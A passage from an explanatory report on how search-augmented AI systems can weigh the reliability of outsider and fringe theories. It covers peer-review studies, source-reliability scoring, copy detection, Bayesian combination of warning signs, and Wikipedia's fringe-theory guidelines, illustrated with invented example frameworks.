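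None of the four was a self-referential fringe framework. Wegener built his case on fossil and rock evidence that others had collected, and outsiders quickly examined the ulcer and COVID-19 claims. Mathematicians took 17 years to confirm Heegner's proof, but he was working on a famous problem stated in standard terms. These cases are a strong reason not to defer to authority, but a much weaker objection to a filter that looks for self-citation and a lack of outside testing.

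A cautious answer could also have been correct before anyone knew who was right. In 1960, it would have been accurate to say that Heegner had published a proof and that specialists believed it had a gap, but not that they had refuted it.

### How often gatekeepers miss important work

Individual cases don't show how common such errors are. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. According to Phys.org's *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), the journals rejected 946 of them. Of the 808 manuscripts eventually published, the 14 most cited had all been rejected by one of the three journals, and editors had turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

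Missing all 14 sounds worse than it is, because a lottery that picked 62 of the 808 papers would also have missed them about a third of the time. Overall, the editors and reviewers did better than a lottery, since the papers they rated higher usually received more citations later. These results suggest that they were good at recognising solid work but poor at picking out the most influential papers. Some of the rejected papers may have suited a specialist journal better.

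*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* gives a more favourable picture of rejection. Papers that one journal had rejected received about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that later published them. The later journal's prestige can't explain the gap, because the comparison is with other papers in that journal. But both studies measure citations, so a correct paper on an unpopular subject would look like a failure in either.

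The timing of citations matters too. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined about 660,000 research articles from 2001. They treated an article as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant subjects:

novelty = Σ (1 − similarity of the two journals), summed over all new pairs

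Two journals count as similar if other articles tend to cite them alongside the same journals. Only 11% of articles contained any new pair of journals. The researchers called an article highly novel if its score was in the top 1% for its subject.

In the 15 years after publication, highly novel articles had 57% higher odds than non-novel ones of being among the top 1% most cited. They were less likely to be in that group in the first two years, and clearly more likely from the fourth year on. The journals that published them also had impact factors about 17% lower than the journals that published comparable articles. A system that relied on early citations or journal prestige would therefore underrate some of the most influential research.

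Much of the later recognition came from other fields. Highly novel articles had 95% higher odds of being highly cited outside their home field, but no significant advantage within it. A system that searched for reactions only among an author's closest colleagues could miss the people who found the work useful.

Highly novel articles also had 15% higher odds of ending up among the least cited 10%, so novelty made both success and failure more likely. This finding offers little support for Framework F. The novelty score counts only references to indexed journals, so F's 480 references to self-published documents would not raise its score.

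Reviewers can penalise novelty even when they don't know who the author is. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran part of a real grant competition at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers, which gave 2,130 evaluations. Authors and evaluators didn't know one another's identities.

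Boudreau and colleagues found that a little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored lower. Evaluators also scored proposals close to their own expertise up to 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the effect of novelty was of similar size. The researchers think evaluators misjudge ideas from outside the established way of working. But nobody knew the proposals' true value, and the researchers could not rule out that highly novel projects really are worse on average.

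### What a filter costs

Wegener and Marshall are famous because they turned out to be right. Popular histories rarely cover the many people who proposed equally bold theories and were wrong, so the famous cases don't show what share of rejected ideas deserved a hearing.

This selection also hides some of the filter's mistakes. People remember only the sound ideas that eventually got through. If an author gave up after several rejections and nobody had the idea again, there is no record of the loss.

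Suppose 10 of 1,000 outsider frameworks are sound, and a filter removes 95% of the unsound ones and 20% of the sound ones.

| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 8 | 49.5 | 57.5 |
| Removed | 2 | 940.5 | 942.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

About 14% of the frameworks that pass the filter are sound (8 / 57.5), up from 1% before filtering. A framework that passes is therefore worth reading closely, but it is still probably unsound, so a retrieval system should not present it as established. The filter also removed two sound frameworks.

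The filter rejects about 470 unsound frameworks for each sound one. It is worth using unless rejecting a sound framework does more than 470 times as much harm as letting an unsound one through. The ratio of those harms could differ greatly between a theory of spinning discs and an untested cancer treatment.

Making the filter stricter removes far fewer unsound frameworks for each additional sound one lost. Suppose a second version removes 99% of the unsound frameworks but half of the sound ones. It passes 5 sound and about 10 unsound frameworks, so a third of what passes is sound. Compared with the first version, it removes about 40 more unsound frameworks and loses three more sound ones, which is only about 13 unsound frameworks removed for each additional sound one lost.

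The result also depends heavily on the starting proportion of sound frameworks. If 100 of the 1,000 frameworks were sound, the first filter would pass 80 sound and 45 unsound ones, so 64% of those that passed would be sound. But it would reject 20 sound frameworks instead of two. A filter tuned on web pages by amateur theorists could therefore reject much more sound work if someone applied it to preprints by working scientists.

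Nobody has measured these rates for real frameworks. The 20% is the hardest to estimate, because estimating it requires knowing which of the removed frameworks were sound.

### An amateur's proof from one prompt

In 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro one of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, he did not know the problem's history, and he got a solution from a single prompt.

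The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The set {4, 6, 9} is an example. The Erdős sum of a primitive set A is:

f(A) = Σ 1 / (a log a), summed over every a in A

In 1966, Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in the set is very large, the sum can exceed 1 only slightly. The best earlier result was an upper bound of about 1.399.

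Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) explain the new method in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*. It divides a number n by a randomly chosen prime power that divides n, then repeats the step with the result. Each such power of a prime p has probability log p / log n. For example, the number after 12 is 6 with probability 28%, 3 with probability 28%, and 4 with probability 44%.

Every number in the resulting chain divides the ones before it, so a chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities that the chain hits each member therefore add up to at most 1. The proof constructs chains that hit each large number a with probability at least roughly 1 / (a log a), which gives the limit on the sum.

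Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem started with the same sequence of moves. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas. The paper, which Price and Tao wrote with six others, uses the method to settle several other problems. The company Math Inc. formalised a version of the proof in Lean, a proof checker.

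Several common signals would have been misleading here. The solution first appeared as a website post, its author had no credentials, and a language model had written the argument. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had tried to prove the conjecture himself, called the raw text "quite poor". An expert had to work out what it meant, so a filter that penalised unclear writing might have removed it.

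But the post addressed a known problem in the field's own vocabulary, so specialists could understand its claim and check it. Once they had checked the proof, Price's lack of training was no longer evidence about the theorem. An author's credentials help a reader guess whether an unchecked argument is correct. They matter less for a short proof than for a claim about sorvic drag, Framework F's invented central process, which someone would have to test in a laboratory.

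Price's success does not show that most proofs amateurs produce with chatbots are sound. He told Scientific American that he sometimes gave Erdős problems to the AI to see what it would produce, and nobody has counted the attempts that failed. Tao describes such results in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

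*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on the same 68 Erdős problems, all open as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four models solved none. Bloom had selected the problems for their interest and difficulty, so the success rate on easier ones is probably higher. OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written papers in October suggests that such figures go out of date quickly.

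A search system that finds an amateur's proof should therefore start with a low estimate of the probability that it is correct, then look for more evidence. If the claim is precise, searching for a formal proof or an expert's comment takes little effort and could change the estimate completely.

### Credentials and AI reviewers

Most correct papers by outsiders are not breakthroughs. In June 2026, a physics journal published a paper on general relativity by a professional composer who had taught himself the subject. Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* reports that a physicist complained to the journal the next day. The physicist argued that the composer's lack of formal education, together with the technical nature of the work, strongly indicated that an AI had generated the paper.

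The composer said he had used AI for phrasing, formatting and help with a verification script, which the journal allows. An editor called his lack of affiliation and background "clearly suspicious". But the journal found no evidence of improper AI use and stopped investigating, although the editor could not be certain that there had been none.

Eric Poisson, the physicist whose online lectures inspired the paper, told Retraction Watch that it was a straightforward exercise with no particular novelty and that he saw nothing objectionable in it. His assessment was more useful than the complaint because he had looked at the physics. A filter based on credentials would have rejected an apparently sound paper, though readers would have lost little in this case.

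AI reviewers can also favour prestigious authors. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading journal. They replaced the real authors' names with invented ones and added one of four real affiliations: Harvard, Stanford, or a less prestigious public university in the same state as one of them. They repeated this many times, collecting 402,500 responses.

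The same papers received lower quality scores with the less prestigious affiliations in the physical, biological and social sciences. Affiliation had smaller effects on decisions to reject a paper, and most were no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of tests. Women at the less prestigious universities, however, faced a more consistent penalty, with lower scores and more recommendations to reject.

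The team collected responses from an old model between December 2024 and February 2025, so current systems may behave differently. But Howell and colleagues cite a separate audit of nine models that also found a preference for highly ranked institutions. Their own test did not include an author with no institution, which is the usual situation for a lone theorist. All ten papers had passed review at a leading journal, so the results don't show how affiliation affects a model's assessment of weak work.

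Models may also respond to style and subject. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) compared two models' scores for 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. The word "we" appeared in 55.5% of the titles and abstracts in one model's higher-scoring half and 39.1% of those in its lower-scoring half. Articles about genes and viruses tended to score higher than those about patients and students. These differences could reflect quality, but the two models also favoured different topics, so at least one must have been biased.

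Hiding the author's name and affiliation is worth trying when a model has to judge an argument, but the model may still recognize the author. GPT-4o-mini initially used the text alone to identify who had really written six of the ten papers, and Howell's team had to change titles and abstracts to prevent this. The model also recommended rejecting anonymous papers slightly more often than papers with a name attached.

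Framework F would be even harder to make anonymous, because a model that had seen the author's other documents could identify the author from the phrase "sorvic drag". Replacing the phrase with a plain description would hide the author better and show whether the claim still made sense without the coined term.

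## Combining the signals into one weight

A search system has to turn these signals into a single judgement of how much to trust a claim. The way it combines them can matter as much as the signals themselves.

### A score for each type of source

The simplest method is the reranking described earlier, in which Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply each document's similarity to the query by λ, the reliability prior for its source type. Besides the values for papers, blogs and AI-generated text, their scale gives 0.90 to government documents, 0.75 to established news, 0.70 to reports by organisations and 0.40 to user-generated text. They set these numbers by hand, but the exact values may not matter much. On four test queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.50 to 0.80 with both their scale and a wider one, but only to 0.55 when they limited the priors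 to a range of 0.25.

A single number for a whole website can be too coarse. In the Icelandic test, Einarsson and colleagues report eight flags against Vísir, a mainstream news portal. Every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece by a member of the public, and the site publishes these pieces in a separate section from its news.

The reranking method has an optional step called smoothing, which adjusts a document's prior using its three most similar neighbours:

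smoothed prior = λ(d) + 0.10 × Σ sim(d, n) × λ(n), summed over the neighbours n

The result can't exceed 1. Smoothing made little difference in the experiment, but it would favour the invented Framework F, whose documents' nearest neighbours are by the same author. If each neighbour has a similarity of 0.9 and a prior of 0.35, smoothing raises a document's prior from 0.35 to about 0.44. For a lone document with the same prior, whose neighbours have a similarity of only 0.3, the prior would rise to 0.38. The author could raise the priors of their documents just by writing more on the same subject.

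### When every result gets the same score

In a data void, a reliability prior has almost no effect. Suppose a search for "sorvic drag", F's coined term, finds documents with similarities of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88. Multiplying each by a prior of 0.35 gives 0.322, 0.315 and 0.308. The order stays the same, so the model receives the same documents.

An absolute threshold would help, since a minimum score of 0.4 would remove all of these documents and keep the peer-reviewed outside paper from the earlier example, which scores 0.475. But the score mixes relevance with reliability, so a peer-reviewed paper on ordinary friction with a similarity of 0.35 scores 0.33 and ranks above F's own definition of sorvic drag. The system should therefore test relevance first, then check separately whether any relevant document comes from an independent source.

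If none does, the system should tell the model explicitly that it found nothing independent. The SMeL Test suggests that models seldom draw this conclusion unprompted when the only source is dubious. But they can report that information is missing when the retrieval system doesn't supply it. In the Icelandic test, 70% of answers from the curated archive included a statement that the archive lacked enough information. Only about 1% of the web answers did, because web search almost always returned something on the topic.

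Another option is to learn the scores from experience. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that raises a source's score when it contributes to a correct answer and lowers it when it contributes to a wrong one. With six simulated sources of varying quality, the system performed 10.7% better than a comparable one without such scores. But this method requires feedback from someone who knows which answers are correct. Nobody has measured sorvic drag, and feedback from F's adherents would raise F's score.

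### Agreement as a measure of credibility

Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, estimate credibility without labels or feedback. They assume that a credible document resembles most of the others that the search returned. Their method converts the documents into vectors and imagines a perfectly true document among them. A document's credibility is 1 / D, where D is its expected squared distance from the true one. Nobody can observe the true document, but under the model's assumptions the distances between three retrieved documents are enough to estimate D:

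D(i) = ½ × (δ(i, j) + δ(i, k) − δ(j, k))

Here δ(i, j) is the squared distance between documents i and j. The system then puts the credibility scores in the prompt or uses them to adjust the model's attention to each document. The prompt version raised the accuracy of one small model, Mistral 7B, from 59.7% to 64.3% on a standard set of questions, but the accuracy of Gemma 7B on another set fell from 26.6% to 22.6%.

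Suppose i and j are two of F's documents and k is the outside paper. Documents i and j are close together (δ = 0.2), and each is far from k (δ = 0.8).

| Document | D | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Each F document | ½ × (0.2 + 0.8 − 0.8) = 0.1 | 10 |
| Outside paper | ½ × (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2) = 0.7 | 1.4 |

For the invented Framework G, the method would give the laboratory's paper, the only independent source, a seventh of the credibility of the author's documents, even though it is the most important source.

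Adila and colleagues warn that their method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable. They consider this rare, and it may be for ordinary questions. But F's author wrote 40 of the 41 documents about F, so any five of them include at least four by that author.

### Correct facts and shared mistakes

A system can also judge a source by its record on facts that other sources cover. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) did this at Google with 2.8 billion statements, such as a person's nationality, that software had extracted from web pages. The method first assumes that every source is right 80% of the time and estimates which statements are true. It then uses those estimates to update each source's accuracy, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The model separately estimates the software's extraction errors so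 that they don't count against the page.

The team scored 119 million pages and found that trust was almost unrelated to PageRank, which measures how well linked a page is. They checked 100 websites with high trust scores by hand and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. All 15 gossip sites they examined were in the bottom half for trust, although 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank. The method could therefore help careful work that few people link to.

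The model would work badly for coined terms because it assumes that every question has one true answer. If only F's documents give a strength for sorvic drag, no other value competes with theirs. With ten possible false values, one source that is right 80% of the time gives its value a probability of 80%. A second such document with the same value raises this to 99.4% if the model treats the two as independent. Neither figure allows for the possibility that sorvic drag doesn't exist. F could also earn a good record by repeating correct textbook facts, which have no bearing on its own claims.

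Treating copies as independent was a known problem. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, had already proposed a way to detect copying through shared mistakes. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two independent sources seldom make the same mistake. Let ε be the error rate, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the fraction of its answers that a copier copies:

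P(same wrong answer | independent) = ε² / n

P(same wrong answer | copying) = cε + (1 − c) × ε² / n

With ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, these probabilities are 0.0004 and 0.16. One shared mistake therefore favours copying by a likelihood ratio of 400, while one shared correct answer favours it by only 1.2.

The researchers tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for computer-science books. Simple voting among the bookstores produced the right list for 71 of 100 books. Discounting the votes of likely copiers raised this to 83. Accounting for each store's accuracy and similar spellings brought it to 89.

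Shared mistakes could reveal a connection between F's author and an apparent supporter. If two websites under different names give the same wrong date for a famous experiment, or cite the same nonexistent paper, they probably have a common origin.

But the 2009 method has to estimate which answers are wrong and which sources copied others at the same time. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) argues that this becomes circular when the dependent sources are the majority, because their shared answer then looks true. It instead uses records of where answers came from, or counts how often sources agree, without first deciding which answers are right. For a coined term, records of origin are safer, since F's documents would agree in any case.

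Other recent work applies the older voting methods to language models. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) obtains a separate answer from each source and gives more reliable sources a larger vote. If all the sources are equally reliable, the method becomes an unweighted vote.

### Grouping documents by origin

A system can avoid much of this trouble by grouping documents before it counts them. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales tested this on news in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026). They first showed language models false claims about invented people. The model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints from different outlets. A note explaining that the reprints all came from one source made no significant difference to phi4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the same note by rejecting every claim,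 including the true ones.

Removing the copies before phi4 saw them worked better. The team inserted claims into real news articles and showed the model only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell only from 51% to 49%. The 9% is probably too low, because the team had also used the same copy detector to help select the articles. This problem doesn't affect the result for articles that a language model had reworded, where the share of false claims accepted fell from 67% to 14%.

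Metales and colleagues recognise reworded copies by counting how many of an article's names, numbers and quotations are missing from an earlier article. If fewer than 40% are new, they treat the later article as a copy. This method caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. It would miss most of F's documents for the same reason, so a system should compare authors before it compares texts.

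Commercial search assistants often cite related sources as if they were separate. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's assistant Yuanbao that had passed an automatic correctness check. Of these, 33.2% supported a main claim with several web pages that traced back to the same evidence. The team also trained a small model to check citations, source independence and the handling of conflicts. Its verdicts matched the benchmark's in 84% of cases, up from 38% before training, so the check does not have to use a large, expensive model.

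For a framework like F, the grouping could work as follows:

1. Put all documents by the same author in one group, including joint papers and any known pen names.
2. Merge groups that rely on the same data, instrument, formula or text. Shared mistakes can help to find them.
3. Set aside any group that mentions the claim without testing it or checking the reasoning.
4. Give each remaining group one likelihood ratio, based on its best evidence.
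5. If only the author's group remains, record that the search found nothing independent.

The 41 documents about F form two groups. The third step removes the outside paper for F but keeps the laboratory's paper for G. If G's author had calibrated the laboratory's instrument, the second step would merge G's two groups until someone ruled out a calibration error.

The number of groups should not determine a claim's weight by itself. Metales and colleagues also tried accepting only claims with two apparently independent reports. This rule rejected the half of the true claims that had only one original source. It would also have rejected G before the laboratory published its measurement.

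### The odds for F and G

Warning signs and outside evidence can be expressed as likelihood ratios and combined by Bayes' rule. Reliability priors span too narrow a range for this. The highest on the reranking scale, 0.95, is only about three times the lowest, so a strong experiment could hardly outweigh publication in a poor venue.

For illustration, suppose that one new theory in 100 is sound, so the starting odds that a theory is sound are 1 to 99. F and G both show three warning signs: the author publishes outside journals, has no academic affiliation and cites mostly their own documents. Suppose also that each sign is three times as common among unsound theories as among sound ones, which gives each a likelihood ratio of 1/3.

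If the signs were independent, their combined ratio would be 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. But they often share a cause. Someone who works outside academia has no affiliation, may struggle to publish in journals, and has few colleagues writing on the same subject. If all three signs only reflect outsider status, the second and third add no information, and the combined ratio is 1/3.

The earlier calculation gave G's confirmed prediction a ratio of 20. Suppose instead that G predicted an exact value that a false theory would almost never match, so the confirmation had an 80% chance if G is true and a 0.08% chance if it is false. The ratio is then 1,000.

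| How the three signs combine | Combined ratio | Probability of F | Probability of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/27 | 0.04% | 27% |
| Partly overlapping (1/3, then 2/3, then 5/6) | 1/5.4 | 0.2% | 65% |
| One sign in three forms | 1/3 | 0.3% | 77% |

F stays below 1% throughout. G is either "probably false" or "probably true" depending on the choice, even though the evidence is the same. The middle row is perhaps the most realistic, since a reader can learn something from self-citation that they can't learn from affiliation.

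The same double counting can happen in the starting odds. If the figure of one in 100 came from a survey of outsiders' theories, it would already include the effect of outsider status. Applying the three warning signs as well would be a mistake, and without them G's probability would be about 91%.

The ratio of 1,000 also depends on how reliable the laboratory is. If there is a 1% chance that a laboratory error would produce the predicted value, the ratio can't be much more than 80, however precise the prediction was. At 80, G is about 3% if the signs are independent and 21% if they are one sign in three forms. Checking the laboratory's work for mistakes is therefore more useful than refining the numbers for the warning signs.

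The method of combination also matters less when there is more evidence. A second independent confirmation with a ratio of only 20 would raise the table's 27% to 88% and its 77% to 99%.

### Thresholds and the harm of error

How probable a claim must be before anyone relies on it depends on the cost of being wrong. Let H be the harm of relying on a false claim and D the harm of failing to rely on a true one, which includes the cost of wrongful discounts. If p is the probability that the claim is true, relying on it does less expected harm when:

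(1 − p) × H < p × D, or p > H / (H + D)

For a harmless theory about spinning discs, the two harms, H and D, might be equal, which would put the threshold at 50%. G passes at 77% but not at 27%. For a claim about an untested cancer treatment that patients might take instead of a proven one, H could be 99 times D. The threshold would then be 99%, and G would fail in every row of the table.

The threshold can be very low for warnings. Suppose G implied that a common laboratory magnet could explode at low temperatures. Ignoring a true warning might do 19 times as much harm as heeding a false one, so the threshold would be 5%. G would pass in every row, but F would still fail.

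These harms are hard to estimate, and a search system often has no information about what the user will do with the answer. It can still sort questions roughly, for example by applying a stricter threshold to medical treatments than to the history of physics. If a claim is close to the threshold, another search for independent evidence is worth the time.

### Curated archives and the open web

A developer can also apply a threshold before the search begins by limiting which pages the system can use. In the Icelandic test, reviewers flagged far fewer sources from the curated archive, but the archive left about half of the questions unanswered. It consisted of expert articles from 2011 to 2013, so it couldn't cover much of the debate in 2026.

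Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers judged 89% of those from the archive and 85% of those from the web factually accurate, which was not a significant difference. They considered 87% of the archive's answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% for the web. The two sets contain different questions, so this comparison only suggests that the archive's main weakness was coverage rather than the quality of its answers.

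A system could search the archive first and turn to the web only when the archive has no answer, but it would need the web often. Of the 179 questions that reviewers assessed both ways, web search answered 82 that the archive did not, and the archive answered eight that web search did not. For a question about sorvic drag, an archive of physics textbooks could explain what is known about rotating bodies, but the system would still have to search the web for F and group what it found by origin.

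Developers also need to test the exact system they plan to release, because even small technical changes may alter which sources reach the threshold. The Icelandic service never cited RÚV, the country's public broadcaster, in 287 web answers. A nearly identical setup, tested a few days apart with a different output format, cited it 50 times in each of two runs.

### How authors adapt

Once authors know which signals a system uses, some will change their documents to suit it. F's author could delete all 480 references to their own work without changing any claims.

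Hiding a warning sign can turn it into an advantage. Suppose that 90% of unsound frameworks and 30% of sound ones have a high self-citation share. A high share then divides the odds that a framework is sound by 3, and a low share multiplies them by 70/10, or 7. If F's author deletes the self-citations, a system that still uses these figures will make F's odds 21 times as high as if they had been left in, while still penalising an author who honestly keeps them. The absence of a warning sign that is easy to hide should therefore count for little or nothing.

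Experiments have tested several kinds of evasion. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave misleading documents false labels from more reliable categories and found them harder to keep out of the results. Metales and colleagues told phi4 to add invented names, numbers and quotations when it rewrote articles. With copies grouped, 34% of false claims were accepted, compared with 14% for plain rewrites. When two outlets agreed on a lie but wrote about it separately, grouping barely changed the share accepted (61%, compared with 62% without it).

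In the 2009 study, Dong and colleagues simulated groups that tried to make a false value win against 25 other sources, 20 of which were copiers. Even 1,000 sources failed when they copied everything from one leader. But six succeeded when they copied only half of the leader's other answers and chose the rest at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough when the leader was accurate about everything else and the others copied 80% of its answers, though overturning five true values at once took more than 700 such sources. A website could try the same approach by surrounding one false theory with reliable textbook physics.

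A system should rely most on the signals that are hardest to fake. A pen name or a bought citation is easy to get, while a measurement by an established laboratory requires the cooperation of people with their own reputations to protect. Keeping the signals secret might slow down dishonest authors, but it would also prevent honest ones from learning what evidence to provide.

Some of the ways authors might adapt to this weighting would be welcome. If a system gives credit for precise predictions with a public date, an author who wants a better score has to publish one. Other researchers can then test it, and a failed prediction would be strong evidence against the theory.

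## Editorial rules for writing the answer

After a system decides how far to trust a claim, it still has to word its answer, which is all most readers will see. Wikipedia's editors have argued since the early 2000s about how to describe theories that experts don't accept, and many of their rules also suit a search-augmented model. The main difference is that a model has to reply when someone asks about a theory that an encyclopedia could leave out.

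### Wikipedia's procedure

CAPipedia, the Civil Air Patrol's wiki, has a copy of Wikipedia's fringe theories guideline, which defines a fringe theory very broadly as an idea that departs significantly from the prevailing view in its field. The definition covers both perpetual motion machines and new theories from working scientists that may later become mainstream. Framework F and Framework G, both invented, would count as fringe in this sense. The label determines which rules an editor applies, but doesn't imply that the theory is false.

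An editor who follows the guideline works through roughly these steps:

1. Look for reliable sources from outside the circle of the theory's author and supporters.
2. Write a separate article only if such sources cover the theory in depth. Adherents' claims about its importance don't count.
3. Give each part of the theory space according to how much those sources discuss it, and omit any part they ignore.
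4. Mention the theory in an article on a mainstream subject only if independent sources connect the two in a serious way.
5. Report how far experts accept the theory, without treating their silence as acceptance or rejection.

The third and fourth steps apply due weight, the rule that a view gets space in proportion to its support in reliable independent sources.

Statements about whether a theory is true need independent sources, because its author would call it true even if it were false. The author's documents are good evidence of what the author claims, but even for that purpose, the guideline allows editors to use them only after an independent source has put them in context.

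Independent sources don't have to be sceptical. In a 2019 debate on Wikipedia's fringe theories talk page (*Fringe theories/Archive 23*), one editor read the rules as requiring mainly sceptical sources to show that a theory merits an article. Others replied that independence was what mattered, and one said he had examples of sceptical sources that weren't independent. The laboratory that confirmed G's prediction is independent, although its result favours G.

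An outsider can also write about a theory without assessing it. According to the guideline, reputable news outlets sometimes publish credulous profiles. One editor on the talk page recalled a story in *The Observer* about a hand-held device that supposedly used DNA and satellites to find missing people anywhere. Asked how it worked, the inventor replied, "science, science, science". A newspaper profile of F's author would be independent, but it would not test sorvic drag.

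Scholars often ignore obscure theories, so the guideline allows less formal sources of criticism under a principle called *parity of sources*. If a theory's main sources are amateurs and self-published texts, criticism of it doesn't have to be peer-reviewed either. A physicist's blog post pointing out an error in F's equations would be acceptable if the physicist were a reliable source on the subject. The guideline also warns editors not to imply that a claim has wide support just because few people dispute it.

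Under the rule of *one-way linking*, an article on a fringe theory should link to the mainstream subject, but the mainstream article usually shouldn't link back. The guideline's example is autodynamics, a rival to special relativity. Its article discusses relativity, but the relativity article should not mention autodynamics, because no reliable source on relativity does. The astronomy article can mention astrology, because many reliable sources explain how the two differ.

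Wikipedia would probably have no article on either F or G. F has no independent coverage beyond a passing mention. G has the laboratory's paper, but the guideline allows editors to exclude a fringe theory that rests on a single primary source, even a peer-reviewed one. This is reasonable for an encyclopedia, since editors can add an article when other researchers take up the theory. But a model that treated G's absence from Wikipedia as evidence against the theory would wrongly discount it.

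### The perennial sources list

Editors used to repeat the same arguments about whether they could cite a particular newspaper or website. Since 2018 they have kept a public list of the outlets that come up most often, with ratings based on past discussions.

| Rating | What it means for editors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | The outlet has a reputation for accuracy and checking facts | *The Times* |
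| Marginally reliable | Editors disagree, or the answer depends on the case | Salon.com |
| Generally unreliable | Editors should normally avoid it | Discogs, a user-written music database |
| Deprecated | Editors may seldom cite it, except for what it says about itself | *Daily Mail* |
| Blacklisted | Software blocks links to it because of persistent abuse | ZoomInfo |

The ratings can vary by subject and date. Editors rate the technology site CNET, for example, as generally reliable until October 2020, when a new owner took over. They reached no agreement about the next two years, and they rate it as generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing AI-written articles.

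A good rating does not mean that editors can use everything an outlet publishes, and other language editions of Wikipedia rate sources differently. The list also covers only outlets that editors have discussed, so it would not include an obscure theorist's website.

### How the rules hardened

Wikipedia's core neutrality rule has always required editors to represent significant views fairly, but their interpretation of it has changed. Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, tracked the opening sections of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism. He sorted them into five categories, ranging from treating a fringe view as normal to stating in Wikipedia's own voice that it is wrong. The articles moved towards stating that the view is wrong, and none moved the other way. The homeopathy article, for example, used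 to report what advocates and critics said, but by 2020 editors had described homeopathy as pseudoscientific in its first line.

Steinsson attributes the change mainly to which editors stayed. Wikipedia's arbitrators settled early disputes over climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006, mostly penalising editors who were sympathetic to fringe views. New guidelines on sources, fringe theories and medicine followed between 2005 and 2008. Editors on the losing side left, adapted, or broke the rules and were banned, which made the next dispute easier for their opponents to win. In 2017, the remaining editors voted to deprecate the *Daily Mail*, and they deprecated 38 more sources over the next four years.

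The study measures how articles describe fringe views, not whether they became more accurate, although articles on subjects like homeopathy probably did. Its "pro-fringe" camp also includes editors who were more supportive of conservatism, so the departures reflect political disputes as well as scientific ones. Steinsson notes that the Croatian Wikipedia has the same core rules but has lent credence to pseudohistory. A developer who copies the rule of due weight into a model's instructions should therefore expect the results to depend on how the model interprets it.

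All 63 articles are about well-known subjects, and the scale doesn't work for a theory that nobody has assessed. This table applies Steinsson's categories to F.

| Steinsson's category | Sentence about F | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fringe normalisation | Sorvic drag slows all rotating bodies. | Presents an untested claim as fact |
| Teach the controversy | F's author says sorvic drag exists, but other physicists disagree. | Invents a debate |
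| False balance | Some scientists doubt sorvic drag, but its author has answered them. | Invents critics |
| Identification of the fringe view | The scientific community rejects sorvic drag, though its author defends it. | Invents a verdict |
| Proactive fringe-busting | Sorvic drag is pseudoscience. | Uses a label that no independent source has applied |

A model can accurately write that only the author has evaluated sorvic drag. It can add that one of the author's claims conflicts with known measurements, as long as it shows the comparison.

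### When editors use "fringe" as an insult

Some editors complain that the guideline groups respectable minority views with nonsense. In 2016, one of them proposed limiting "fringe" to ideas that were obviously bogus according to the consensus. Eight editors opposed the change and two supported it. Opponents feared that promoters of quack treatments would use a narrow definition to argue that the rules didn't apply to them.

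One participant asked how the existing definition would apply to the five competing explanations for zebras' stripes, since even the older ones were not generally accepted. Another answered that theories based on well-established evidence can compete without any of them being fringe. That seems right, but applying it requires judging the evidence, and the guideline's short definition mentions only distance from the prevailing view.

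In 2018, another editor complained on Wikipedia's fringe theories talk page that people routinely called well-sourced views fringe in order to delete them. Others asked for examples and got none. In a similar discussion on Wikipedia's fringe theories noticeboard (*Fringe theories/Noticeboard/Archive 92*, 2023), one editor said that others sometimes gave a view no space when 10% or even 40% of the sources supported it. She declined to give examples, saying they would inflame the discussion. The complaints may be justified, but these discussions don't show how often the problem occurs.

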